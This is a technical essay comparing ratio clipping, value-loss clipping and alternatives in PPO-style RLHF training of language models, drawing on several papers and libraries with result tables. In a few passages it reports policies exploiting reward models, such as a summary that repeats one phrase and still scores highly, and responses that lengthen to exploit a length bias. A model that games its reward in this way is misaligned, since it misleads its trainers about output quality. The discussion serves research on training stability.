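The difference came from the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's step by a measure of its recent gradients plus a small constant. PyTorch's formula makes that constant much smaller than TensorFlow's does at the start of training, so the first steps are larger. When Huang and colleagues rewrote PyTorch's Adam to use TensorFlow's formula, the difference nearly disappeared.

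| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip fraction | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest policy ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest policy ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |

With OpenAI's optimizer, clipping affected fewer than one token in 200, and the most extreme ratios were only slightly outside the clip range. PyTorch's Adam raised the clip fraction more than fourfold and the KL divergence about sixfold. These measurements come from the very beginning of training, when the two optimizers differ most, so we can't infer from them how often ratios are clipped over a whole run.

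The difference mattered more for larger models. Results were roughly similar with the small GPT-2, but with GPT-2 XL, the largest version, PyTorch's Adam caused much larger spikes in the KL divergence from the starting model, despite ratio clipping at 0.2. In one run the divergence reached 17.5, against a target of 6. Reproducing OpenAI's working configuration therefore requires matching the optimizer as well as the clip range.

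### What the training libraries use

OpenAI later used RLHF for further work on summarization and for InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions. The settings then spread further through libraries that other developers built to let anyone run similar training.

Hugging Face's documentation page for TRL, *PPO Trainer*, cites the 2019 code, OpenAI's later summarization code and the reproduction by Huang and colleagues. It gives 0.2 as the clip range for the policy ratio. A newer copy of TRL's configuration file on Hugging Face also has 0.2 as the default clip range for the value loss. TRL logs a separate clip fraction for the critic, so users can see how often value-loss clipping takes effect.

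Clipping can have no effect on a run even with the default of 0.2. The first example command on the Hugging Face page, meant as a quick check that the trainer works, makes one pass over each batch without splitting it. PPO so takes only one gradient step per batch, and neither ratio clipping nor value-loss clipping can affect that step.

An example configuration in the documentation of verl (version 0.4.1), another open library for reinforcement learning on language models, also sets the ratio range to the usual 0.2. The library adds a second limit, which its page on PPO calls dual-clip. Standard PPO puts no upper limit on the gradient of an action with a negative advantage whose probability has risen. Dual-clip caps that action's term in the objective once the ratio passes a threshold, 3 by default. With an advantage of −2 and a ratio of 10, the standard term is −20, but dual-clip holds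 it at −6 and the sample's gradient becomes zero.

The PPO code in PyTorch's training library torchtune shows the inheritance most directly. It has separate clip ranges for the policy ratio and the value loss, and its comments link to the paper by Schulman and colleagues, the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, and eight lines of OpenAI's Baselines code. Huang and colleagues point to the same eight lines as the origin of value-loss clipping in the 2019 code.

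The agreement among these libraries is therefore weak evidence that value-loss clipping helps. Their developers took the rule from the same OpenAI code, and OpenAI published no experiment to justify including it. The agreement does show that people have trained models successfully with the rule in place. Hugging Face tested TRL on summarization with a one-billion-parameter model and reports that an automated judge preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent for the model before reinforcement learning.

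### Why someone might leave the settings alone

Cost is the main reason for keeping the inherited settings. To run OpenAI's original code, Huang and colleagues needed an eight-GPU machine that cost $31.21 an hour. One summarization run took almost four days and cost about $3,000. Comparing four clip ranges with three runs each would have cost about $36,000 and occupied one machine for nearly seven weeks. The GPUs were busy only about 30 per cent of the time, so better software would lower the cost, but later models are far larger than GPT-2, which raises it.

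Even that experiment would hold all the other settings fixed. A team that can do only two or three full runs of a large model can't search thousands of configurations the way Andrychowicz and colleagues did for robots, so it has to copy a configuration that worked or guess at a better one.

The robot results also give some support to copying, since Mustafaoglu and colleagues found PPO sensitive to the clip range when the other settings stayed fixed. A team that can't retune those settings has good reason to keep 0.2 along with the settings people have used with it, though 0.3 might do just as well after retuning.

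The robot experiment's finding against value-loss clipping matters less for such a team, because the experiment could have missed the benefit of a rule that mainly prevents failed runs. But no experiment has shown that value-loss clipping prevents them, so this is more a reason to be cautious about removing it than to be confident in keeping it.

The original configuration worked reliably only on some tasks, which is a bigger weakness in the case for copying it. Huang and colleagues did not try to reproduce OpenAI's summarization results in full because they found the training slow and brittle. The reward rose, but they struggled to get the model to copy whole sentences from the source text and skip irrelevant openings, as Ziegler and colleagues had described.

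The ICLR Blogposts version of *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* includes some of the resulting summaries. One, of a post about a strained relationship with relatives, repeats "We're dating now" over and over. The reward model scored it 2.09, about two standard deviations above the starting model's average. Even with the inherited clipping rules in place, the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. Both rules limit the size of individual updates, so neither can stop a policy from drifting toward bad text that scores well.

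A configuration can work even if some of its parts don't help. The success of the 2019 code shows that value-loss clipping didn't make learning impossible, but finding out whether it helped would require training again without it.

### How Zheng and colleagues tested PPO-max

Zheng and colleagues cite both Engstrom and colleagues and Andrychowicz and colleagues, and argue that advice from work on robots and games should be checked on language models because the tasks and data are very different. They then tried many of the common additions to PPO and kept those that seemed to make training stable.

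Most of these experiments used a Chinese-language model with 7 billion parameters, already trained on a million examples of instructions and answers. The prompts for reinforcement learning were 20,000 ordinary requests and 8,000 meant to provoke harmful replies. The policy generated 128 responses at a time, and the optimizer processed them in groups of 32, taking four gradient steps per pass. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic, and both rose gradually over the first tenth of training.

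The policy's learning rate was 28 times lower than the one Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks and 14 times lower than their rate for summarization. Learning rates for models of such different sizes aren't directly comparable, but taking small steps, and few of them per batch, suggests that most policy ratios stayed close to 1.

Zheng and colleagues compared settings mainly by tracking the reward, the KL divergence from the starting model, the length of the responses and their perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model) during training. They trained on a random subset of their data and stopped each run once they had seen enough to compare methods, so many runs never reached their best performance.

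Zheng and colleagues judged a setting by whether it delayed or prevented pattern collapse, their term for what happened in their basic PPO runs. The policy found patterns that the reward model overrated, and its responses grew longer and more predictable. They had good reason not to rely on the reward, because it kept rising and the training losses converged, yet people and GPT-4 did not judge the responses to be better.

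In the robot studies, Andrychowicz and colleagues tested which settings gave the highest reward after tuning, while Zheng and colleagues tested which ones let training continue without collapse. A setting could do well on one test and poorly on the other.

### The clip range and the KL penalty

Zheng and colleagues discuss ratio clipping in an appendix on minor techniques. They tried several clip ranges and found that the choice had little effect on the results. None of the ranges kept training stable the way a KL constraint did.

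The second finding is what we would expect from the formulas, at least if the constraint was the reference-model KL penalty used in the main experiments. Pattern collapse builds up over thousands of updates, and ratio clipping, unlike the penalty, does not limit the total drift from the starting model. The experiment shows that ratio clipping can't replace that penalty, but not whether PPO needs clipping to make several updates on one batch.

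Small updates probably explain the first finding. If almost every ratio stays between 0.9 and 1.1, ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all produce nearly the same training run. Zheng and colleagues also report that with the KL penalty, the policy improved while its divergence from the starting model stayed near zero, which fits this explanation. They do not report the clip fraction for the clip-range test, so it is hard to tell whether clipping was harmless or inactive. The result is a reason not to tune the range in a similar setup, but it provides little evidence about training with a much higher learning rate or many more steps per batch.

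Zheng and colleagues consider the KL penalty critical, but its importance may also depend on the setup. They note that Anthropic used a much smaller penalty weight, 0.001 instead of 0.05, and found no significant effect on training.

### Several other kinds of clipping

PPO-max involves more clipping than the two rules in OpenAI's PPO code, and the results for one kind don't carry over to another.

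| What is clipped | What Zheng and colleagues found | Part of the PPO-max recipe as described? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Steadier training for a time, but the best limit was hard to find | Yes |
| Advantage | Similar effect to reward clipping, but more sensitive to the limit | Not listed |
| Value loss | Conflicted with changes to the advantage | Yes |
| Policy ratio | Different ranges gave similar results | Not listed |
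| Gradient length | Hard to see any difference between limits | Yes |
| Entropy bonus (a reward for keeping choices varied) | Training failed after a 10 per cent change in the limit | Not listed |

The recipe's description omits ratio clipping, but this may not be significant, since Zheng and colleagues include clipping in their general account of PPO. They treat it as a standard part of one version of the algorithm rather than an optional addition.

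Zheng and colleagues clipped rewards severely in some tests. They subtracted the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation and clipped the result to between −δ and δ. One of their settings was δ = 0.3. If the rewards were normally distributed, this would clip about 76 per cent of them. Most responses would then get either +0.3 or −0.3, and the policy would learn little more than whether a response was above or below average.

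Training with δ at 0.3 was stable for a while, but the measures kept rising together, and Zheng and colleagues infer that a longer run would have collapsed too. Looser limits led to larger changes in the policy and higher rewards later on. Zheng and colleagues did not take the higher rewards as proof of better responses, and they advised clipping rewards loosely and using other methods to restrain the policy.

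### Value-loss clipping in the final recipe

In another appendix, Zheng and colleagues combined changes to the reward, the advantage and the value loss. They found that changes to the advantage and to the value function conflicted during training. They name two combinations that could converge:

- reward scaling, which divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, together with value-loss clipping;
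- normalizing and clipping both rewards and advantages, without value-loss clipping.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO* therefore recommends against mixing such modifications. Yet its final recipe, PPO-max, normalizes and clips the rewards and also clips the value loss, which matches neither combination.

The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. The reported conflict was between the advantage and the value loss, and the steps listed for PPO-max don't include clipping the advantage. The recipe may therefore have avoided that conflict while still going against the general advice. It also adds a KL penalty and trains the critic before the policy begins to change, either of which might stabilize an otherwise unstable combination. Zheng and colleagues show the full recipe training stably for 10,000 steps, so the combination can work.

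Zheng and colleagues don't compare that run with an otherwise identical one that leaves the value loss unclipped, so value-loss clipping might have contributed to the stability, made no difference, or slowed the critic's learning slightly without causing visible problems. They say they selected the most effective strategy for each component, but we can't tell from the joint test why they chose value-loss clipping over the alternative that also converged.

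Knowing PPO-max's reward limit and value clip range would help show how much value-loss clipping restricts the critic. If rewards were clipped at 0.3 and the value range were 0.2, every return would lie between −0.3 and 0.3, ignoring KL penalties. A critic that initially predicted zero could then make two-thirds of the largest possible correction in one batch, so value-loss clipping would rarely matter. If the reward limit were 5 instead, the same value range would allow only one twenty-fifth of the largest correction, and clipping could slow the critic considerably.

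The paper's description of PPO-max doesn't state either clip range and refers readers to the released code for details. The introductory page of that code, MOSS-RLHF (2023), lists scripts for training in Chinese and English but gives no clip ranges either. People who cite PPO-max to support value-loss clipping at 0.2 are therefore citing a number that isn't in the paper's description of the recipe.

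### What the human evaluation compared

Human judges preferred the models trained with PPO-max. On prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, they chose the English model's response 62 per cent of the time and the response from the same model before reinforcement learning 5 per cent of the time, with the rest tied. On ordinary requests the figures were 44 and 30 per cent. Zheng and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the models with ChatGPT on harmful prompts. After reinforcement learning, the English model lost 24 per cent of these comparisons, down from 45 per cent, and the Chinese model lost 29 per cent, down from 37 per cent.

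These improvements are real, and they are the best evidence for copying PPO-max as a whole. But each comparison is between the complete recipe and a model trained without reinforcement learning, so the gain includes the effects of the reward model, the prompts, the KL penalty and everything else in the recipe. A PPO run without value-loss clipping might have done as well or better.

The evidence on individual settings is training curves, with no reported variation between repeated runs. Huang and colleagues saw large differences between random seeds in the KL divergence of GPT-2 XL, so a single pair of curves could easily be misleading. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly one model size and aimed for stability more than for the best final performance. They never measured how value-loss clipping affects the best achievable reward for a language model, so their results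 don't contradict the finding that it lowers that reward on robot tasks.

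## The case that clipping is rarely needed

Zheng and colleagues found that the clip range hardly affected their RLHF runs, probably because their updates were small. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that RLHF changes a language model so gradually that PPO rarely has anything to clip, and that a much older and simpler algorithm gets better results. The simpler algorithm also saves memory because it doesn't need a critic, one of the four models PPO usually keeps loaded (along with the policy, the frozen starting model and the reward model).

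### A strong start and few likely tokens

Ahmadian and colleagues accept that large updates on old samples can wreck an agent that starts with random behaviour, but argue that RLHF differs because its policy starts as a competent language model. Given a prompt and the words so far, only a few continuations are plausible, so the set of likely actions is small even though the vocabulary is large.

"Back to Basics" examined a version of Llama-7B already fine-tuned on dialogue, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. After the first token of a response, the model put about 60 per cent of its probability on the most likely token and more than 90 per cent on the top 16. The paper infers that destructively large and noisy gradients are far less likely when training such a model than in the usual reinforcement-learning benchmarks.

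The measurement describes a typical position in a response from the starting model. It doesn't cover the rare tokens that share the remaining tenth of the probability, and a 60-token response sampled at those rates could contain up to six of them. It also doesn't show how far the policy moves in one update, which depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as the starting point.

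### From PPO to the plain policy gradient

It takes three changes to turn PPO's policy update into the plain policy gradient. Without clipping, every sample has the update direction

A · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

Dropping the ratio leaves

A · ∇ log π(a | s)

which has the form of the plain policy gradient. The two expressions are identical on the first step of a batch. On later steps, dropping the ratio changes a sample's weight by as much as the ratio has moved, so a token whose ratio has reached 1.1 loses about a tenth of its weight.

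The remaining change concerns the advantage. PPO normally uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the critic's error at each step. With no discounting, that error is

δ_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and the advantage estimate is δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} and so on, with λ between 0 and 1. Suppose a response has three tokens, the critic predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 before them, and the response finally scores 1. Ignoring KL charges, the errors are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. With λ = 0, the first token's advantage is 0.2 and depends entirely on the critic. With λ = 1 it is 0.5, which is the final score minus the critic's first prediction, because the intermediate predictions cancel. The critic then supplies only a baseline, the yardstick that PPO subtracts from the return.

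Setting λ to 1 makes the estimate noisier but removes the bias that a poor critic introduces. Ahmadian and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on Llama-7B, and reward rose as λ approached 1. This supports their view that noise is a smaller problem in RLHF than in robot control.

The paper calls the result of all three changes Vanilla PG. It still treats each token as an action and trains a critic, though with a plain squared error. The paper then simplifies further to REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm, which treats the whole response as one action. A moving average of past rewards replaces the critic, so there is no value loss to clip. The paper's preferred version, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), also has no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline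 of 2 and an advantage of 4.

### The test with both clips off

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue data, with and without clipping, and compared the training reward. Turning off ratio clipping and value-loss clipping together made no meaningful difference. When they also removed the ratio, with λ set to 1, the reward rose slightly if anything. Across all their combinations of model and dataset, clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss per batch on average.

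The settings explain much of this. Every algorithm took two gradient steps per batch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is partly why the policy moved slowly. PPO could clip samples only on the second step, whereas in the original robot experiments it could clip on 319 of the 320 steps. (If the 5 per cent is an average over both steps, the figure for the second alone could be close to 10 per cent.) The result justifies dropping the clip with similar settings, but it doesn't show that a language model could be trained without it for ten passes over each batch.

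The test removed both clips at once, so it can't separate their effects. If ratio clipping helped a little and value-loss clipping hurt a little, the two effects could cancel out. Ahmadian and colleagues write that they turned off value-loss clipping because Engstrom and colleagues had observed that it noticeably affected learning. But Engstrom and colleagues did not list value-loss clipping among the features with significant effects in their robot study.

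Training reward is also an imperfect measure, as Zheng and colleagues' runs showed, so two runs with similar reward curves could produce text of different quality. Ahmadian and colleagues also kept the reference-model KL penalty on throughout, with a weight of 0.10 for HH, and call it crucial because the text becomes less coherent without it. Their experiment removed the limit on each update but kept the one on total drift from the reference model.

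### What the win rates compare

In the main result of *Back to Basics*, the basic policy gradient beats PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's output to a reference text from the dataset. The table also includes a second dataset, TL;DR, made up of Reddit posts to summarize, and a second model, Pythia-6.9B.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
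|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla PG | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Vanilla PG leads PPO by 2.8 to 20.3 points and REINFORCE leads PPO by 3.1 to 23.3, so neither range quite matches the headline range, which seems to take one end from each comparison.

Little of the gain can come from removing the clip, because removing it alone barely changed the reward on Llama and HH, where the 20-point gap appears. Vanilla PG also drops the ratio and sets λ to 1, and REINFORCE changes the definition of an action and removes the critic.

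The PPO baseline may also have been weak. Its responses on HH with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for Vanilla PG and 47.2 for REINFORCE, which suggests that something went wrong in the run. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO, and a wider search might have found a better configuration. The table is good evidence that simple methods work well for RLHF, but we can't conclude much about clipping from it.

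### Removing the clip but keeping the ratio

The ratio weights each sample to correct for its age, and it also determines which samples PPO clips. Vanilla PG removes both functions together. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) later removed each one separately from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's ratio clipping but has no critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and normalizes each response's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

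They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Like Ahmadian and colleagues, they took two gradient steps per batch. Dropping the ratio as a weight but keeping the clip had almost no effect over 300 training steps, while dropping the clip but keeping the weight made training unstable.

So the ratio's weight seems dispensable, as Ahmadian and colleagues thought, but their conclusion about the clip doesn't hold in this setup. The number of steps per batch can't explain the disagreement because it was the same in both studies. The KL penalty is a more likely reason, since Zhang and colleagues left it out of these runs. When they removed both the ratio and the clip, training collapsed unless they added a sufficiently strong KL penalty. The tasks, models and reward sources also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

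The size of the advantages also matters. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, remained stable for 300 steps without the clip. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates per sample. If one response in a group of eight is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it.

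They also give a reason to doubt that concentrated probabilities make updates safe. If an update changes the probability of one token from p to p + δ, the smallest possible KL divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately

δ² / (2p(1 − p))

For the same δ, this is about 25 times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. By this measure, the same change in a token's probability therefore changes the policy more when that probability is near 1 than when it is near 0.5. Tokens with probability near 1 have small raw gradients, which should limit how far their probabilities move, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the Adam optimizer largely cancels differences in gradient size.

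Their alternative to clipping, based on this idea, discards any response whose average log-probability per token exceeds −0.15 (a typical token probability of about 0.86). Training was stable without a policy ratio or clipping, whereas discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps. The models were small (1.5 to 3 billion parameters), but the result suggests that a strong, confident starting policy can cause instability as well as protect against it.

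### Clipping-Free Policy Optimization

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, remove the clip in a different sense. Their method, CFPO, adapts an objective that other researchers had developed in simulated environments. It replaces the clipped term with

L = r·A − (|A| / 2ε) · (r − 1)²

The squared term penalizes each sample whose ratio moves away from 1, and ε is still 0.2 in the reasoning experiments. The table shows how the objective changes as the ratio rises, for an advantage of +2. A positive slope pushes the token's probability up, and a negative slope pushes it down.

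| Ratio | Slope with PPO's clip | Slope with CFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −3 |

With CFPO, the push weakens as soon as the ratio leaves 1, reaches zero at 1.2, and reverses beyond that. CFPO therefore still limits each update, but in a different way. It is stricter than clipping inside the range, and it pulls samples back from outside the range, which clipping can't do. Despite the name, its results are not evidence that a language model can be trained without a limit on each update.

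For RLHF, Çağatan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with RLOO advantages. They used the default settings of OpenRLHF, an open training library, and changed only the objective. The table compares the clipped and quadratic versions with the starting model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model as judge, IFEval checks whether responses follow exact instructions, and the last column averages six general tests on subjects such as science and school mathematics.

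| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| RLOO with clip | 21.8 | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| CFPO | 20.1 | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| RLOO with clip, no KL penalty | 22.1 | 16.4 | 8.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 22.5 | 16.1 | 11.6 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

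The raw judge scores are close, but CFPO scores higher once AlpacaEval adjusts for length, and it loses much less of the starting model's ability. With the clip, responses grew longer during training as the reward rose, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the reward model's bias toward long answers. Removing the KL penalty made little difference to CFPO, though its default weight was only 0.0001.

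CFPO's reward rose more gradually, and a model that learns more slowly also drifts less. Both objectives used the default learning rate, so we can't tell whether a clipped run with a lower rate, or one stopped earlier, would have preserved just as much. The table gives one score per setting and no spread between repeated runs.

The reasoning experiments are a harder test of the constraint. Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems with no KL penalty and varied how many times they reused each batch. The figures are percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems.

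| Model | GRPO, 4 passes | GRPO, 8 | GRPO, 16 | CFPO, 4 | CFPO, 8 | CFPO, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.8 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 38.0 |
| 3B | 64.8 | 46.2 | 22.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| 7B | 72.2 | 71.0 | 0.2 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 20.6 |
| 1.5B-Instruct | 54.4 | 37.0 | 10.0 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| 3B-Instruct | 61.2 | 45.0 | 8.0 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| 7B-Instruct | 77.4 | 76.4 | 8.0 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 |

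With two passes, clipped GRPO and CFPO scored within four points of each other on every model, so the form of the constraint mattered little in the range where Ahmadian and colleagues worked. By 16 passes, clipped GRPO had collapsed on almost every model. CFPO held up much better, but it broke down on the 7B base model and its score fell on the smallest model.

CFPO did worse than GRPO on easier problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, the 7B base model scored 66.1 per cent with CFPO and 76.2 per cent with GRPO after four-pass training. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker instruction-following, because models trained with CFPO more often left answers unfinished or wrote in the wrong language.

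It isn't certain why CFPO is more stable. In a separate set of runs on the 3B model, the KL divergence between successive policies was similar for both methods, so smaller policy changes don't seem to explain it. CFPO had fewer ratios outside the clip range, and its policy lost randomness more slowly.

### Training only on fresh samples

Clipping has no effect when training takes only one gradient step per batch. *SPELL* (2025), which describes a self-play method for training language models on long texts, drops the clip from its objective for this reason.

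In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. Training consisted of 90 updates, each using 2,880 attempts (32 at each of 90 tasks). They left the clip in the formula but confirmed from their logs that the ratio stayed at 1. The share of ordinary test tasks completed rose from 32.4 per cent before training to 83.2 per cent after, averaged over four runs of the test.

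When Pu and colleagues instead split each batch in half and updated on the halves in turn, the score fell by 17.4 points. Clipping could act on the second update, but it evidently didn't prevent the drop. Stale samples may account for only part of the drop, because the split also doubled the number of updates and halved the number of samples in each, and they trained each version only once.

Two other studies changed the number of updates per batch. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that splitting or reusing batches generally lowered test performance and made the policy lose entropy, or randomness, sooner. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost entropy faster as updates per batch rose from one to two to four, but that it earned a higher reward on the training problems. These findings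 are compatible because a policy can fit its training problems faster yet generalize less well.

Reusing samples without a clip was riskier on control tasks. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that plain policy-gradient methods stayed close to the old policy with one pass over each batch, but collapsed with five passes and eventually with two. Training with a single pass was stable but slow, and the agents had learned nothing useful by the time the five-pass versions failed. Ahmadian and colleagues' two-step runs on language models did not collapse, which gives some support to their claim that fine-tuning is more stable than control tasks.

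Fresh samples don't guarantee stability, though. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on Countdown with one update per batch, and after an initial improvement the policy drifted far from the starting model and collapsed within 800 steps. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. They attribute the collapse to the lack of an active clip, but their clipped comparison run took two updates per batch, and clipping never affects the first of those either.

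Pu and colleagues saw no collapse with a KL penalty ten times weaker, but they stopped after 90 updates. In their run without the penalty, the policy's entropy had fallen to 0.038 by then, compared with 0.217 when the penalty was used, and the final test score was 7.0 points lower. Every sample in that run was fresh, so ratio clipping could not have prevented the decline.

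## The case that a large vocabulary breaks the ratio test

Ahmadian and colleagues wanted to drop clipping because they thought language models rarely need a limit on each update. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that they do need one, but that PPO limits the wrong quantity. In their view, the ratio test is too strict with unlikely tokens and too lenient with likely ones. They think this matters little for an agent with a handful of actions, but a lot for a language model that chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them unlikely at any given point.

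### One draw from a skewed distribution

The argument starts from the total variation distance, which equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks whether |r − 1| is within ε only for the token the model sampled. Qi and colleagues point out that this in effect estimates the average from a single draw, which works badly if |r − 1| varies a lot between tokens.

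Suppose an update raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and scales all the others down in proportion. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is 0.0099. Half of |r − 1|, computed on a token sampled from the old policy, equals this distance on average, but no single draw gives the right value. In 9,999 draws out of 10,000, the sampled token is one of the others, whose ratio is about 0.99, so the estimate is about 0.005, half the true distance. In the remaining draw, the ratio is 100 and the estimate is 49.5, which is 5,000 times too large and impossible for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

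The total variation distance matters because it limits how wrong PPO's objective can be. The older guarantee behind TRPO becomes useless without discounting, which is how people usually train language models, because one of its terms is divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Qi and colleagues derive a version for responses of at most T tokens. The true gain in expected reward is at least the gain that the unclipped objective predicts, minus

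2ξ · T(T − 1) · D_max²

where ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value and D_max is the largest total variation distance at any position. For responses of 1,000 tokens that score 0 or 1, this penalty stays below 0.1 only if D_max is below about 0.0002. A second bound replaces the penalty with 4ξ times the expected sum of the distances over the response, so that sum would have to stay below 0.025.

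In practice, Qi and colleagues allow a single token's probability to change by up to 0.15 or 0.2. Most tokens probably change much less, but the guarantee doesn't cover thresholds this loose. The theory is a good reason to measure total variation distance, but it doesn't determine the limit.

### A rare token and a common one

Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tokens. The first token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so if its advantage is positive, PPO removes its gradient, although its probability changed by less than 0.01. The second token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, just above the lower limit of 0.8, so it keeps its gradient even though its probability changed by 0.19, about 19 times as much.

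A ratio of 100 would be extreme for a single batch, far above any that Huang and colleagues measured at the start of their RLHF runs. But the argument doesn't depend on such a large jump, because a rare token reaches the clipping limit after a very small absolute change in its probability. The table shows where ratio clipping takes effect with ε = 0.2.

| Old probability | A rise stops earning reward at | Probability gained | A fall stops earning reward at | Probability lost |
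|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.00002 | 0.00008 | 0.00002 |
| 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | no limit | at most 0.01 | 0.792 | 0.198 |

If a token's probability rises by 20 per cent per batch, it takes 26 batches to go from 0.0001 to 0.01 and four to go from 0.5 to 0.99. The actual counts can be lower, because clipping doesn't keep ratios inside the range.

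The last row has no upper limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BandPO* that the ratio of a token with old probability p can't exceed 1/p. The upper limit of 1.2 therefore never takes effect for a token that is already above 1/1.2, or 0.83. They conclude that no single range suits every token. Letting a token at 0.08 rise by 0.4 in one batch would require an upper ε of about 5, but the same ε would permit a rise of 4.0 for a token at 0.8, which can rise by only 0.2.

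The complaint that clipping is too strict with rare tokens is stronger than the complaint that it is too lenient with common ones. A token whose old probability is above 0.83 can't reach the upper ratio limit of 1.2, but this does little harm because its probability can rise by less than 0.17. More generally, a token's probability changes by its old probability times r − 1, so a token whose ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2 changes in probability by at most 0.2.

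Qi and colleagues propose replacing the ratio test. One version of their test measures this change in probability directly, and in most of their large runs it allows changes of up to 0.2. That limit would also allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. Their stricter limit of 0.15 would block it, and their version based on the KL divergence would block it once the token's probability fell below about 0.92. They attribute unstable training mainly to tokens with negative advantages whose probability falls by more than 0.5. Every such token has a ratio below 0.5, so ordinary clipping would also remove its gradient if it used the same old probabilities.

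How easily a token reaches the clip limit also depends on how the network produces probabilities. The network gives each token a raw score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A token with probability 0.0001 reaches a ratio of 1.2 when its logit rises by 0.18 relative to the others, but a token with probability 0.99 reaches a ratio of 0.8 only when its logit falls by 3.3. The rare token also gets a larger gradient, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. This is almost 1 for the rare token and 0.01 for the common one.

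Clipping blocks rare tokens as soon as their probability starts to rise, which is a drawback if the goal is for the model to find new behaviour. However, these samples also have the largest gradients, so limiting them may be a sensible way to reduce noise.

### Robots with many motors

In robot control too, the clip range did not set a fixed limit on how far each motor's behaviour could change. Suppose an update shifts the mean of each motor's bell curve by a tenth of its standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged. The logarithm of the policy ratio is then normally distributed with mean −d²/2 and standard deviation d, where d is the combined shift, equal to 0.1 times the square root of the number of motors. The figures in the table come from this formula, not from measurements during training.

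| Motors | Robot with that many | Samples with a ratio outside 0.8–1.2 | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.5% | 0.04 |
| 3 | Hopper | 24% | 0.07 |
| 6 | HalfCheetah | 41% | 0.10 |
| 17 | Humanoid | 63% | 0.16 |

On Humanoid, the same change per motor puts about 14 times as many samples outside the clip range as it would with a single motor. Whether those samples lose their gradients depends on the signs of their advantages.

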